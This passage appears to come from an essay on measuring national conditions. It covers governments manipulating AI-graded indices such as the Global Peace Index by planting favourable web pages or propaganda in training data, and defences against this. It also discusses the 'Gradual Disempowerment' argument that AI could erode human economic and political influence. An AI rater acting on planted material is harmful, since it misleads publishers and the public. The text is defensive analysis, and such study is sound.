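The Global Peace Index is exposed to this problem, because the model that grades internal conflict relies on what it finds on the web.

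### Defending an AI rater

One defence is to fix the evidence in advance. The publisher chooses a set of documents for each country, such as court records, reports by human rights groups and local newspapers, and the model may use nothing else. This stops a government from raising its score by flooding the web just before the grading, and lets outsiders repeat the test. But it doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and governments would have a reason to influence the chosen sources instead. The publisher could measure this weakness by adding an invented favourable article to the set and seeing how much the score changes.

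Developers can also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed Russian state propaganda from the training data of a model for European languages, using sources such as Latvian regulators' decisions to block certain sites. It also filtered some subjects, including gay rights, because Russian law effectively bans one side of the argument. In the Chinese case, blocking official sites would have missed most of the material because other websites had copied it. Filtering by subject catches more but requires developers to make political judgements about what counts as propaganda.

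Several models are safer than one if they fail independently. Suppose each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of giving a manipulated grade. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three read the same planted page and always fail together, the chance is still 10 per cent, and their agreement may give the publisher false confidence.

Models from different regions should make more varied errors, but those errors don't necessarily cancel out. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a model's region of origin influences its political judgements, through its training data, its languages and local rules on content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model could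 be a poor rater of China even if it added variety. Publishing each model's score separately would be more informative than publishing an average.

Human review is the third defence. It would be too expensive for specialists to check every grade, but they could check every country whose grade has changed. This would catch a sudden, unexplained improvement, though it would miss a grade that should have fallen and didn't, which may be what a government wants after a crackdown. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of unchanged grades, and any country where independent reporting has recently become scarce.

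### GDP without workers

A score can also become misleading without manipulation, if the economy changes so much that the score no longer depends on how most people live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to GDP.

Today most economic growth needs human labour, so firms have to pay people and governments have to keep them reasonably healthy and educated. If AI systems could do nearly all work more cheaply, output could keep growing without most people's labour. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100, of which 60 goes to wages. AI then doubles GDP to 200 but cuts the wage share to 20 per cent. Total wages fall from 60 to 40, while the income of those who own companies, machines and land rises from 40 to 160.

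GDP could keep rising even if most households spent less, because firms could build data centres and power stations for other firms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst case of this scenario, in which people who have lost their jobs can't afford basic necessities.

The loss of income is avoidable in principle. If the government in the example taxed the owners' 160 at 30 per cent and shared the proceeds among households, they would get 48 on top of their 40 in wages. The total of 88 is more than they had before. Households that owned shares would gain further.

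The loss of influence would be harder to repair. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would depend on its people much less, even while it paid them an income. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose control of their economies and governments in this way, even if no AI system were openly hostile or suddenly became much more capable.

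*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection has some force, because mass unemployment could cause riots, a collapse in consumer demand or a political backlash against AI, any of which might halt the investment that growth depends on. The resulting fall in GDP would then be a warning after all. Such disruption is less likely if people lose their jobs slowly, because they would have fewer moments at which to resist together.

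Oil-producing countries offer a partial comparison, because their governments can also raise money without taxing most citizens. Equatorial Guinea fits the pessimistic account, while Norway doesn't. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. No country has yet shown whether democratic institutions would last if neither the economy nor the state needed most people's labour.

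Household income, which is on the proposed UN dashboard, would show the first kind of loss. The second might not appear in any current index, because elections could continue on schedule even when officials no longer needed to pay attention to voters.
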